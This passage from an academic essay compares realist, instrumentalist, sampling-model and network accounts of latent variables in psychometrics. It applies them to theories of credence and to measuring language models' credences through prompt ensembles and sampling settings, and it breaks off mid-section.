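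The statistician David Bartholomew thought the puzzle arose because psychometricians had treated John's position as a fixed unknown, when the model treats it as a random variable. On his view, the test scores leave a range of probable values. In the example, 95% of the probability lies between about −0.6 and 1.8, and he thought researchers should report this range as they would for any imprecise measurement. Peeters agrees about reporting it but denies that this removes the difficulty, since infinitely many sets of scores remain compatible with the model. The contributors to a journal's 1996 special issue on the question disagreed sharply.

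A realist can accept all the mathematics and still say that one of these sets contains people's actual positions, even though we can't tell which from the tests. This is consistent, but something other than the model must then determine what the factor refers to. Indeterminacy is awkward for instrumentalists as well. John's position on the factor can't be a summary of his answers, because his answers don't determine it. Instrumentalists should therefore say that the estimate of his position is the summary, and that the factor is only part of the method for calculating it.

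Adding indicators reduces the indeterminacy. Peeters proves that, under mild conditions, it vanishes if and only if the number of indicators grows without limit. A hundred tests with loadings of 0.5 would give an *R*² of 0.97, and any two admissible sets of factor scores would correlate at least 0.94. Peeters suspects that factor analysis may not suit ordinary psychological questionnaires, but recommends it for data with hundreds or thousands of variables. If the model adequately describes how the data arose, Peeters thinks that successfully recovering the factor justifies commitment to its reality.

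Indeterminacy should be a smaller problem for ensemble credences than for intelligence, provided that the extra prompts don't share phrases that push the answers in the same direction. A researcher can easily put a hundred prompts to a language model, whereas a person given a hundred reworded versions of the same puzzle can't be expected to answer each one independently.

### Accepting a model without believing it

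Hood argues that it makes sense to test a reflective model only if evidence could in principle justify believing it. Peterson replies with van Fraassen's distinction between belief and acceptance. Accepting a model means using it for explanation and prediction, and it requires believing only that the model fits the observations. Researchers check this fit when they run a confirmatory factor analysis. Peterson calls this position methodological empiricism.

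His main example is a questionnaire about psychological needs at work. It has twelve items, such as "I feel competent at my job", for three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness to other people. An exploratory analysis of 1,200 responses gave each item a loading on each of three factors. If researchers ignore loadings below 0.3, as one common guideline recommends, each of the twelve items belongs to only one factor. If they follow another guideline, for samples of this size, and count every loading above 0.162, some items belong to two factors, and removing those leaves six items.

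Both models passed the usual tests of fit. On one index, where values above 0.9 are acceptable, the longer version scored 0.946 and the shorter 0.998. On an index of error, where values should be below 0.08, they scored 0.058 and 0.019. Peterson considers the models mutually exclusive. A realist who took the data to justify believing each model would therefore also have to believe that each is false. An empiricist can believe without contradiction that both models fit the data, and can choose between them on practical grounds, such as the time people need to fill in the questionnaire or the advice to have at least three items per factor.

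This argument has two weaknesses. First, Hood claims only that belief in such a model could be justified in principle, and that claim stands even if evidence that supports two incompatible models equally well justifies belief in neither. Second, it is doubtful that the models are incompatible, because if each of the twelve items depends on just one need, so does each of any six of them. Peterson says that the factors differ because different items define them, but a realist would deny that items define factors.

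Hood also asks why anyone who cares only about fit would choose a reflective model when a formative one fits the data equally well. Peterson replies that researchers want to explain why people's answers vary, and that an explanation is just an empirically adequate answer to a why-question and need not describe a cause. This account of explanation seems too weak, because when we ask why people who agree with one item about competence tend to agree with another, we are presumably asking what causes them to.

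The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele takes a position between realism and instrumentalism. He calls a questionnaire score a constructed measure, which researchers make by combining the answers. He thinks that something real lies behind the answers and has effects, but that it usually has many dimensions, so no single quantity in the person corresponds to the score. Researchers can still study how the score relates to later health.

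### Weights and new items

Realists ask why an instrumentalist would use the factor model's weights. An instrumentalist has reason to use them to predict performance on further items of the same sort, but not to predict school grades.

In a one-factor model, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 correlate 0.40. A third test with a loading of 0.6 correlates 0.48 with the first and 0.30 with the second. A regression that predicts the third test from the other two gives them weights of 0.43 and 0.13, a ratio of about 3.3 to 1. If the third test has a loading of 0.9 instead, the weights are 0.64 and 0.19, in the same ratio. The factor model also weights the two tests in this ratio when it estimates the factor. Weights in this ratio are therefore the best ones for predicting any new item that fits the model, and an instrumentalist can defend them without assuming that the factor exists.

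The realist can then ask why new items should fit the model. Borsboom and colleagues mention a long-standing complaint that instrumentalists cannot explain why their models predict successfully. If the latent variable is merely a convenient summary of performance on four puzzles, it is a remarkable coincidence that it also predicts success on a fifth puzzle written after the weights were chosen, whereas a common cause would explain this.

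Psychologists write new items to resemble the old ones and drop those that don't correlate with the rest, so they may partly create the regularity. Items could also correlate without a common cause, because they influence one another or draw on overlapping abilities. The complaint is strongest when predictions succeed for new items that look quite unlike the old ones.

### The five-prompt mean as a summary

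The five prompts gave a mean probability of 0.69 for the question about the Tagus and the Ebro, and 0.20 for the second pair of rivers. An instrumentalist uses these means to predict the answers to a sixth prompt, such as "Is the first of these two rivers longer than the second?", and expects "yes" about 69% of the time for the first pair and 20% for the second. If such predictions are usually close, the mean is a good summary.

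The mean can also be useful in practice. A company might send a question to a human expert whenever the mean falls between 0.3 and 0.7, on the assumption that the language model's answers are least reliable in that range. Whether this works is an empirical question, but it could work even if each prompt set off a different computation and the network contained no single quantity for how likely the Tagus is to be the longer river. In that case 0.69 would be useful even though it described only the answers.

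Instrumentalism also offers a better way to choose prompts than operationalism does. An instrumentalist can compute the mean with and without the fourth prompt for many propositions, and keep the set of prompts whose mean better predicts answers to new prompts.

The difficulty comes when a prediction fails. Suppose a prompt describes a geography lesson and asks the language model to correct a pupil's statement about the two rivers, and the resulting probability is 0.30. A realist will want to know whether 0.69 was a wrong estimate of the model's credence or whether the lesson made the model answer contrary to its credence. An instrumentalist thinks there is no such fact to discover. She can restrict the summary to short, direct questions, or add the new prompt and accept a mean of about 0.63.

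## Network and sampling models: correlated answers without a common cause

People who solve number series also tend to solve verbal analogies. The third position in this dispute is that something real produces such correlations, but that it is not a single attribute such as general intelligence. The tests may draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, or a few larger abilities may help one another develop. Some psychologists explain depression in a similar way, as a group of symptoms that cause one another.

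### Thomson's sampling model

Spearman's evidence for general intelligence was a regular pattern in the correlations between mental tests, known as a hierarchy. If four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor, the first test correlates 0.56 with the third and 0.48 with the fourth, while the second correlates 0.35 and 0.30 with them. The first test's correlations are both 1.6 times the second's, because 0.8 is 1.6 times 0.5. Spearman inferred a general factor from ratios like these.

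Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, replied to Spearman that the same pattern of correlations can arise without a general factor. He kept developing the idea for decades, and psychologists now call it the sampling model or the bonds model.

Suppose the mind contains *N* small elements, or bonds. People differ on each element, the elements are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of one. Test *i* draws a random share *p*ᵢ of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of the elements drawn. The variance of the scores is then *N p*ᵢ. Two tests have *N p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ elements in common on average, and only these contribute to the covariance. The expected correlation is therefore

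$$r_{ij} = \frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i}\,\sqrt{N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}$$

The expected correlation is a product of two numbers, one for each test, as in the one-factor model. Each number is the square root of the test's share of the elements, which takes the place of its loading. If there are 1,000 elements and two tests draw 640 and 250 of them, they should have about 160 in common and correlate 0.40, like two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5. The actual overlap varies by chance, so the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.016 around 0.40 with 1,000 elements and about 0.05 with 100. The sampling model therefore matches a one-factor model closely only when there are many elements.

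In this model, the total of all 1,000 of a person's elements behaves like Spearman's factor. It correlates 0.8 with the first test and 0.5 with the second, and among people with the same total the two tests are, on average, uncorrelated. The total therefore passes the statistical checks for a common cause, but it does not cause the scores. If training strengthened one of the 750 elements that the second test leaves out, a person's total would rise but their score on that test would stay the same. The total depends on the elements, as socioeconomic status depends on income and education.

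Thomson concluded that Spearman's general factor was "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon" (quoted in Tredoux, 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*). Tredoux thinks the sampling model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and that its arguments from chance merely repeat its assumptions. He also objects that the sampling "would require an oracle", presumably because nobody can list the elements or say which ones a test uses.

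As far as the correlations go, the behaviour of the total supports the charge that Thomson's model restates Spearman's. But Spearman and Thomson would still disagree about what happens when training changes a single element. Tredoux adds that Thomson never claimed to describe how the mind physically works.

The fit of a single factor also depends heavily on the elements being drawn at random. If verbal tests drew mainly on verbal elements, they would share more elements than expected by chance, and would correlate too highly with one another for a single factor to fit.

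Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the bonds model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* and argued that correlations between test scores cannot distinguish it from Spearman's model. *Measuring mental capacity*, a sequel, shows how to fit the bonds model to data and stresses that the two theories still imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

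### Abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's model the elements never affect one another. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism, after the ecologists' term for species that benefit each other. A child with a large vocabulary can follow an explanation of fractions more easily, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In their model, each ability grows according to

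$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is its growth rate, and *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, given the child's genes and surroundings. The first term makes the ability grow quickly and then level off at *K*ᵢ. The second term adds the help it gets from the other abilities, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when

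$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose a child has four abilities, each with a *K* of 10, and every *M* is 0.1. All four settle at 14.3. A second child is identical except that her *K* for vocabulary is 12. Her vocabulary settles at 16.4 and her other three abilities at 14.5, because each gains a little from her higher vocabulary.

If the four *K*s vary independently across children, with equal variances, the final abilities still correlate 0.27 with one another. A one-factor model with four loadings of 0.52 implies the same correlations. A psychologist who tested the children as adults would find a general factor, although no general ability had influenced their development.

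The help must be fairly weak, because with four abilities and an *M* of one third or more, growth never levels off. Bartholomew and colleagues doubt that mutualism clearly improves on Spearman's or Thomson's model. But mutualism does give a specific account of why correlations arise, whereas Thomson's elements are hard to identify with anything.

### Depression as a network of symptoms

The same idea applies to mental disorders. Psychiatrists often speak of depression as an underlying condition that produces low mood, poor sleep and fatigue. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) describes the alternative that Cramer and colleagues proposed in 2010 and Borsboom and Cramer developed in 2013. Someone who sleeps badly loses energy, which lowers their self-esteem, and they lie awake brooding about it. On this view, depression is the group of symptoms that keep one another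 going, and no separate condition needs to cause them.

This account may also explain why people with one disorder often have another, which Caspi and colleagues explained by their general factor *p*. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, illustrate it with five symptoms. Irritability and chronic worrying belong to generalized anxiety disorder, depressed mood and weight problems belong to major depression, and sleep problems belong to both. In their network, worrying affects mood only through sleep. Someone who worries a lot may start to sleep badly and then become depressed. Among people who sleep equally badly, worrying and depressed mood would be unrelated.

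How strongly symptoms affect one another also matters. Epskamp and colleagues suggest that a person with weakly connected symptoms might become depressed only after something as serious as the death of a spouse, while an annoying phone call might be enough for a person with strongly connected symptoms.

### The Ising model

To compare this account with a latent variable model, psychologists need a formula for the network. They borrowed one from physics. Wilhelm Lenz proposed it in 1920 to describe magnets, and his student Ernst Ising studied it further. In the Ising model, each particle points up (+1) or down (−1) and tends to point the same way as its neighbours. In psychology, +1 can mean that a person has a symptom or answers an item correctly, and −1 that they do not. The probability of a pattern of answers *x* is

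$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \mu_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}\omega_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big)$$

Each μ is a symptom's own tendency to be present, and each ω is the coupling between two symptoms. A positive coupling makes it more likely that both are present or both absent. The constant *Z* makes the probabilities of all patterns sum to one.

Suppose three symptoms have no tendency of their own and the coupling between each pair is 0.5. If all three have the same value, each of the three pairwise products is 1, so the exponent is 1.5. If one differs from the other two, one product is 1 and two are −1, so the exponent is −0.5.

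| Pattern | Number of patterns | Exponential | Probability of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree | 2 | 4.48 | 0.356 |
| One differs | 6 | 0.61 | 0.048 |

All three symptoms therefore agree with probability 0.71, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. Any two agree with probability 0.807 and disagree with probability 0.193, which gives a correlation of 0.61.

### Turning the network into a latent variable model

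Nothing in this example is latent. Still, a few lines of algebra turn it into a Rasch model with exactly the same probabilities.

Let *S* be the sum of the three values. Squaring *S* gives the three squares, which are all 1, plus twice the sum of the products of pairs. The couplings therefore contribute *S*²/4 to the exponent, apart from a constant that *Z* absorbs:

$$P(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{S^2}{4}\right)$$

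The square ties the three symptoms together. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, credit the mathematician Mark Kac with seeing how to remove it. For any number *a*,

$$e^{a^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{2a\theta-\theta^2}\,d\theta$$

This holds because 2*a*θ − θ² equals *a*² − (θ − *a*)², and the area under exp(−(θ − *a*)²) is √π whatever *a* is. Setting *a* to *S*/2 gives

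$$e^{S^2/4} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\theta x_1}\,e^{\theta x_2}\,e^{\theta x_3}\,e^{-\theta^2}\,d\theta$$

Each symptom now has its own factor. To turn these factors into probabilities, divide each by *e*^θ + *e*^(−θ), the sum of its two possible values, and multiply the rest of the formula by the same amount:

$$P(x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{3}\frac{e^{\theta x_i}}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}\right] g(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad g(\theta) \propto \left(e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}\right)^3 e^{-\theta^2}$$

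For a fixed θ, the three symptoms are independent, and each is present with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−2θ)). This is the Rasch model with an ability of 2θ and a difficulty of zero. Someone with a θ of 1 has each symptom with probability 0.88, whether or not they have the others. Averaging over *g*, the distribution of θ across people, gives the probabilities in the table, 0.356 and 0.048. If the symptoms had tendencies of their own, each μ, with its sign reversed, would become a difficulty.

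In the example, *g* has two humps, at about −1.3 and 1.3, whereas psychologists usually assume that a latent variable is normally distributed. Marsman and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by simulating 10,000 people with 20 equally coupled variables. With couplings up to about 0.05, a Rasch model with a normally distributed latent variable fitted adequately. By about 0.07, a statistical test rejected the normal distribution. A mixture of two normal distributions improved the fit at stronger couplings, so a researcher can keep the latent variable by dropping the assumption that it is normally distributed.

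Most networks need more than one latent variable. Epskamp and colleagues consider a chain of three symptoms in which the first is coupled to the second and the second to the third, both with strength 0.5. The equivalent model has two latent variables, one for the agreement among all three symptoms and one for the contrast between the first and the third. In general, the couplings form a square table, and researchers can rewrite the corresponding part of the exponent as a sum of squares. Kac's formula then replaces each square with a latent variable. A single latent variable is enough if every coupling is the product of two numbers, one for each symptom.

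The translation is not unique, because the couplings do not determine the diagonal of the table. Multiplying a symptom's value by itself always gives 1, so an entry on the diagonal adds the same constant to the exponent for every pattern. Marsman and colleagues show that different choices for the diagonal can produce very different loadings without changing the probability of any answer. Researchers should therefore be cautious about giving each latent variable in such a model a psychological name.

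### The same probabilities with different causes

The Ising result is harder for a realist to dismiss than the artificial common causes that Suppes and Zanotti constructed. In it, a network of equally coupled symptoms reproduces the Rasch model's curves, with one number per person, even though the symptoms have no common cause.

The network and the common-cause model give the same probability for every pattern of answers that a researcher would observe without intervening, but they differ on what an intervention would do. Suppose a doctor could make the first symptom appear without directly affecting anything else. The probability of the second symptom would rise from 0.50 to 0.81 in the network, but it would stay at 0.50 if θ were a real common cause.

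Kruis and Maris describe another process that yields these probabilities, in which the answers neither have a common cause nor affect one another. Suppose people answer each of three questions by tossing a coin. A researcher keeps every questionnaire with three matching answers but only 13.5% of the others, discarding the rest as careless. The three answers match in 71% of the questionnaires that remain, and the selection alone produces a correlation of 0.61 between each pair of answers.

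Epskamp and colleagues call the latent variable a "convenient fiction" in cases where a network produced the data. They acknowledge that the network could instead be the fiction, since an unobserved common cause can produce data that a network model fits. Finding such a cause independently, for instance a shortage of serotonin in the brain, would refute the network account. They do not expect anyone to find one, and suggest that psychometricians would do better to favor network explanations. That seems reasonable for sleep and fatigue, where most people can confirm the connection from experience, but the equivalence of the two models gives no reason to prefer either.

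### Criticisms of network psychometrics

Some critics doubt that researchers can estimate these networks reliably. An Ising model of 15 symptoms has 120 parameters, made up of 15 tendencies and 105 couplings. Epskamp and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of three people per parameter, or 360 people here, and say that psychological samples are often far too small. Researchers therefore commonly use a penalty that sets weak couplings to exactly zero. A coupling near the cut-off may then appear in one sample but not in another.

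In 2017 Forbes and colleagues reported that networks of depression and anxiety symptoms replicated poorly across samples. Borsboom and co-authors reanalysed the data and concluded that the networks replicated well. Part of the disagreement may be about what has to replicate. Two networks can be similar overall and still differ on whether worrying is directly connected to sleep, which a therapist choosing a treatment would want to know.

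Because the penalty removes weak couplings, it can also produce a sparse network when a common cause affects every symptom, even though every pair should then remain connected after controlling for the other symptoms. Epskamp and colleagues reply that researchers can use the data to choose between this penalty and one that shrinks couplings without removing them. They simulated 500 people's answers to ten items, once from a model with two latent variables and once from a sparse network. The procedure selected pure shrinkage for the first data set and almost pure removal for the second. This is encouraging, but they tested only one data set of each kind, and real data may come from a mixture of the two models.

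Researchers also estimate most symptom networks from questionnaires that many people each answered once. As with factor models, a connection found across people need not exist within any one of them. Researchers have therefore measured the same people repeatedly. Rowland and Wenzel, for example, asked 125 students to rate eight feelings six times a day for 40 days, and estimated a network for each student. They tested whether mindfulness training weakened the influence of one moment's feelings on the next, and found no significant effect.

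The most serious complaint is that the connections often have little theory behind them. An estimated coupling is a statistical association, and the formula doesn't give it a direction. In physics, the theory of magnetism explains why neighbouring particles align. Marsman and colleagues accept that psychologists need a comparable justification before they read couplings as causes. They suggest that it could come from observations of patients, general knowledge about people, or experiments on individual symptoms. This is a fair standard, but researchers have estimated many more networks than they have justified this way. Some now try to write a theory of a disorder as a computer simulation and then check whether it produces the observed associations.

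Statistically, the two kinds of model increasingly look complementary. A latent variable model describes what all the indicators have in common, and a network model describes the correlation that remains between each pair. Researchers can look for clusters in a network to decide how many factors to try, or combine the models. For instance, two questions about the same reading passage could both depend on a latent reading ability and also be directly connected, which would account for the correlation that the ability does not explain. Using both models this way does not settle whether the reading ability exists.

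A network model does not plausibly explain the answers to the five prompts about the Tagus and the Ebro, because answers to separate prompts cannot influence one another. Thomson's model is harder to dismiss. Each prompt could draw on a different but overlapping subset of many features inside the language model. The answers would then be correlated across pairs of rivers even if no single feature represented which river is longer.

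## Realists and instrumentalists about credence, in people and in language models

Philosophers and economists disagreed about credences, much as psychologists disagree about intelligence, decades before anyone tried to measure a language model's credences. We can't observe a person's credence directly, so we infer it from what she says, how she bets and which options she prefers. We can then ask whether the credence causes these things or merely describes them.

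### Mental states or descriptions of choices

Suppose Ana takes an umbrella to work. A mentalist thinks that her high credence in rain and her dislike of getting wet together caused her to take it. Keeling and Street describe mentalism as the view that credences are psychologically real states which, together with utilities (numbers for how much someone values each outcome), explain what a person does. A behaviourist treats credences and utilities as formal constructs derived from preferences. On this view, which is common in microeconomics, "Ana's credence in rain is 0.7" describes a pattern in her choices among umbrellas, taxis and bets.

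Mentalism resembles realism in psychometrics, since it treats an unobserved state as a common cause of many observed responses. But it makes a stronger claim than Borsboom and colleagues allowed for intelligence, because it is about causes within one person. For example, it can claim that Ana would have left the umbrella at home if she had been less confident of rain that morning.

Behaviourism resembles instrumentalism, but a behaviourist has to work out a person's credences and preferences at the same time. If Ana turns down a bet on rain, she may doubt that it will rain or she may dislike gambling.

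A mentalist has to explain how a mental state can come in degrees. On Jerry Fodor's theory, believing something means having a sentence-like representation in the mind that plays a certain role, and such a representation seems to be either present or absent. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) answers that degrees of belief involve a person's dispositions to form such representations and to take attitudes towards them. So a realist about credence does not have to suppose that Ana's brain contains the number 0.7.

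### What a representation theorem proves

Behaviourists need a way to get from preferences to numbers, and representation theorems provide one. The best known, Leonard Savage's, starts from a person's preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state the world might be in. The preferences must satisfy certain axioms. One is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice to prefer tea to juice. Another is the sure-thing principle, which requires that if two acts have the same outcome when it rains, the person's preference between them depends only on what happens when it doesn't.

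Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all his axioms, there is exactly one probability function *P*, and a utility function *u* that is unique apart from its zero and unit, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

$$EU(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

A simplified case shows how a preference can fix a credence. Suppose Ana is indifferent between winning €100 if the Tagus is longer than the Ebro and winning €100 if she draws a red ball from an urn with 69 red balls and 31 black ones. The prizes are the same, so the two bets have equal expected utility only if her credence that the Tagus is longer is 0.69. Savage's construction does not require urns whose probabilities are known in advance.

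Philosophers have used representation theorems to say what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to justify rules of rationality, such as the rule that credences should obey the laws of probability. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can do neither. One difficulty with the first use is that real people's preferences violate the theorems' axioms. If Ana prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, Savage's theorem assigns her no credence in anything, but she surely still has an opinion about the weather.

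A realist can use a representation theorem too. According to the paper *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, decision theorists have rarely separated the problem of justifying claims about rational belief from that of measuring degrees of belief. To measure credences, one can assume that they exist and that people choose by expected utility, then use the theorem to calculate them from people's choices. Psychologists do something similar when they assume a one-factor model and estimate intelligence from test scores. Used this way, the theorem provides no independent evidence that credences exist or that people choose by expected utility.

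### Zynda's other belief function

Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, challenged that assumption. Savage's probability function is unique only if we assume the expected utility rule. With a different rule, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

Take the function *b* = 9*P* + 1, which runs from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. Ana's degree of belief that the Tagus is longer is then 7.21, and that it isn't, 3.79. These sum to 11, whereas probabilities would sum to 1. The new decision rule is to multiply the utility of each outcome by *b*, add up the results, and subtract the sum of the utilities.

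Suppose a bet gains Ana 10 units of utility if the Tagus is longer and costs her 20 if it isn't.

| | Degrees of belief | Weighted sum | Subtract | Value of the bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 0.69 and 0.31 | 6.9 − 6.2 = 0.7 | nothing | 0.7 |
| Alternative rule | 7.21 and 3.79 | 72.1 − 75.8 = −3.7 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 6.3 |

Ana accepts the bet on either account. The alternative rule always gives nine times the expected utility, so it ranks every pair of acts the same way, and we couldn't tell from any of her choices which function describes her beliefs. Zynda concluded that a person doesn't necessarily have probabilities just because we can represent her as having them. A realist who thinks Ana has them must appeal to something besides her preferences, such as the greater simplicity of the usual account.

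One reply is that *b* is only *P* in different units, as Fahrenheit is to Celsius. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Edward Elliott asks whether such alternatives are different psychological models or notational variants, and proposes an account of when two representations are equivalent. In Zynda's example they seem to me to be notational variants, since the new rule just undoes the change of scale. But this limits what a realist can claim. A credence of 0.62 is twice a credence of 0.31, while the corresponding values of *b*, 6.58 and 3.79, have a ratio of about 1.7. So the claim that Ana is twice as confident of one thing as of another needs more support than the fact that a probability function fits her choices.

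Psychologists meet a similar problem when a model with five factors and a model with six types of people imply the same correlations. Those two models at least give different accounts of what people are like, and other features of the data can sometimes separate them. It isn't clear that *P* and *b* give different accounts of anything. Smolin and Wilder's rule for anchoring latent credences to the probabilities a language model reports is a reasonable convention, but a good fit to the answers would not show that the rule is more than a convention.

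### Credence without a definition

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that philosophers should stop defining credence by preferences or bets. They describe a Zen monk who is confident that he is looking at one mountain and not another, but is indifferent among all outcomes. He therefore has no preference between betting on the mountain and betting against it. No representation theorem gives him a credence, yet he seems to have one. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating degree of belief as a primitive concept, which we understand through its role in our theories about how people think and act.

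Treating credence as primitive is close to realism in psychometrics, because it separates credence from every indicator of it. But a psychologist who proposes a common factor also predicts a pattern of correlations, which the data may contradict, while someone who calls credence primitive makes no such prediction. Leaving credence undefined also gives little help with unfamiliar cases. A language model that continues text without preferring anything might have credences, like the monk, or none at all, and deciding which requires a further theory.

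### Interpretationism

David Lewis and Daniel Dennett took positions between mentalism and behaviourism. In 1974 Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes and wants. The right answer is the one that best satisfies certain constraints. Karl should come out as mostly doing what makes sense given his beliefs and desires, and mostly believing what someone with his evidence would believe. Dennett held that any system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires. We predict a chess computer's moves this way when we suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules.

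Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe the standard as a balance between simplicity and accuracy across hypothetical circumstances. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is about as simple as explaining it by gravity, but it predicts less accurately what the apple would do in other circumstances. When a woman buys a coffee, explaining her action by the behavior of her cells would be far more complicated than explaining it by her desire for coffee, and not accurate enough to justify the added complexity. According to interpretationism, the woman therefore has the desire for coffee, but the apple has no desire to reach the ground.

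Interpretationists agree with behaviourists that we can attribute beliefs and desires without finding anything hidden. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that the relevant conditions are publicly observable, and gives the example of a language agent (a program built around a language model) whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If the agent goes on to plan the party, the simplest good explanation of its behaviour may well mention that goal.

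In psychometric terms, interpretationism is instrumentalism with one important change. An instrumentalist considers a credence useful if it summarizes the system's answers well, while an interpretationist holds that the system really has the credence if it belongs to the best overall explanation. An estimate of the credence can therefore be wrong even if there is no hidden cause. For example, the mean of five answers can be a poor estimate of the credence in the explanation that would best fit the answers to thousands of prompts.

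In the geography lesson, a request to correct a pupil lowered the model's probability that the Tagus is longer from 0.69 to 0.30. An instrumentalist could only leave this prompt out or include it in an average. But an interpretationist can ask whether a credence of 0.69, plus a tendency to find fault when asked for a correction, explains the model's answers better than a credence that changes with the prompt. Answering that would require many other prompts, with and without requests for corrections.

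Lederman and Simon Goldstein have applied interpretationism to chatbots. On their approach, whether a chatbot has beliefs and desires depends on whether the best explanation of its behaviour includes them. Lederman and Mahowald mention that a language model's use of a new name to refer to a new thing may need to be explained by beliefs and desires. They don't claim to establish interpretationism, and call its picture of belief stark and perhaps counterintuitive.

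Interpretationism is counterintuitive because it gives so little weight to inner workings. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table written in advance. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, so it is hard for an interpretationist to deny that it has beliefs, though most people would attribute beliefs only to whoever wrote the table. A mentalist can say that the machine has no internal state that functions as a belief.

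### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street defend three claims, about what researchers mean when they attribute credences to language models, whether such credences exist, and whether anyone can currently measure them.

They hold, first, that researchers generally mean these attributions literally. "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed Fight Club" looks like a description of the model, and researchers support such statements with measurements. It can't be shorthand for a next-token probability, since it is about a film and not about which word comes next. Nor is it just a way of reporting a useful number. If researchers only wanted numbers that match how often answers are right, they would have no reason to care where the numbers came from. But many say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated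 person.

Borsboom and colleagues similarly argued that psychologists who estimate intelligence commit themselves to the existence of what they estimate. Both arguments show what researchers assume but give us little reason to believe it.

Keeling and Street next ask what would have to exist for a language model to have credences. They choose the mentalist reading because researchers mostly cite reported confidence and repeated answers as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. Researchers also expect credences to give some insight into how a model works, which a construct derived from its choices could not do. On this reading, researchers claim that language models have the same kind of mental state as people, realized in a computer instead of a brain. This claim requires that different physical systems can have the same mental state, which functionalists accept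 because they define a mental state by what it does.

The behaviourist option may deserve more attention now than it did in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues have since tested whether language models' preferences satisfy axioms of rational choice, which is the kind of evidence a behaviourist would want.

A model's statement that it is 75% sure is weak evidence that it has a credence, since training on human text would produce such statements even if it had none. Keeling and Street think an inference to the best explanation is more promising. Some language models can navigate a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Perhaps they can do this because they have degrees of confidence about where things are. But they might also succeed by picking up statistical patterns in language, so credences are only one possible explanation.

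Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, can also predict better than chance whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street accept this as evidence that the activations carry information about truth. They point out that probes could also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might not be a credence, which would need to pair a proposition with a degree of confidence. They conclude that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive.

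Third, they claim that current methods might fail to detect credences that exist. They reason that any credence a model has must be encoded in its weights. But the share of "yes" answers also depends on the temperature and the sampling method, which the user chooses. In top-*p* sampling, the system draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. If "yes" has a probability of 0.62 and "no" has 0.38, a threshold of 0.5 leaves only "yes", and the model appears certain. With a threshold of 1, the model answers "yes" 62% of the time.

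As with temperature, they answer by proposing a setting that adds no distortion, in this case a threshold of 1. Repeated sampling then recovers the model's own next-token probabilities. This removes a known source of error but gives no reason to think that these probabilities reflect a credence, just as keeping a testing room quiet doesn't make the test a measure of intelligence.

They have no settled answer for differences between prompts. In a footnote, they suggest that some variant of repeated sampling might deal with different wordings of a question, but that it would need its own theoretical justification. A prompt ensemble, which averages over wordings, is one such variant. It avoids favouring any one wording, but that doesn't explain why the average should measure a credence.

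### A definition from assent and dissent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more optimistic. They first ask whether a language model has beliefs at all. Belief requires more than carrying information, since tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife but the snow doesn't believe anything. Even an internal representation is a belief only if it is supposed to be true. For example, someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake by believing they are, but not by imagining it.

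A model trained only to predict text is supposed to match its training data, and a false representation that helps it do so is not defective. Hofweber and colleagues therefore deny that such a model generally has beliefs. They think a model may acquire beliefs if people reward it for truthful answers, if it receives information through something like perception, or if its makers select the training text for truthfulness. Training text that was true only by accident wouldn't be enough.

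Under this last condition, two models with identical weights might differ in whether they have beliefs. This could happen if two developers trained them on the same true text, one because it is true and the other without caring whether it is. The models would answer every question alike, which is hard to reconcile with the mentalist idea that beliefs explain behaviour.

For a model that does have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues define its credence in a proposition *p* by its response to "Is it the case that *p*?":

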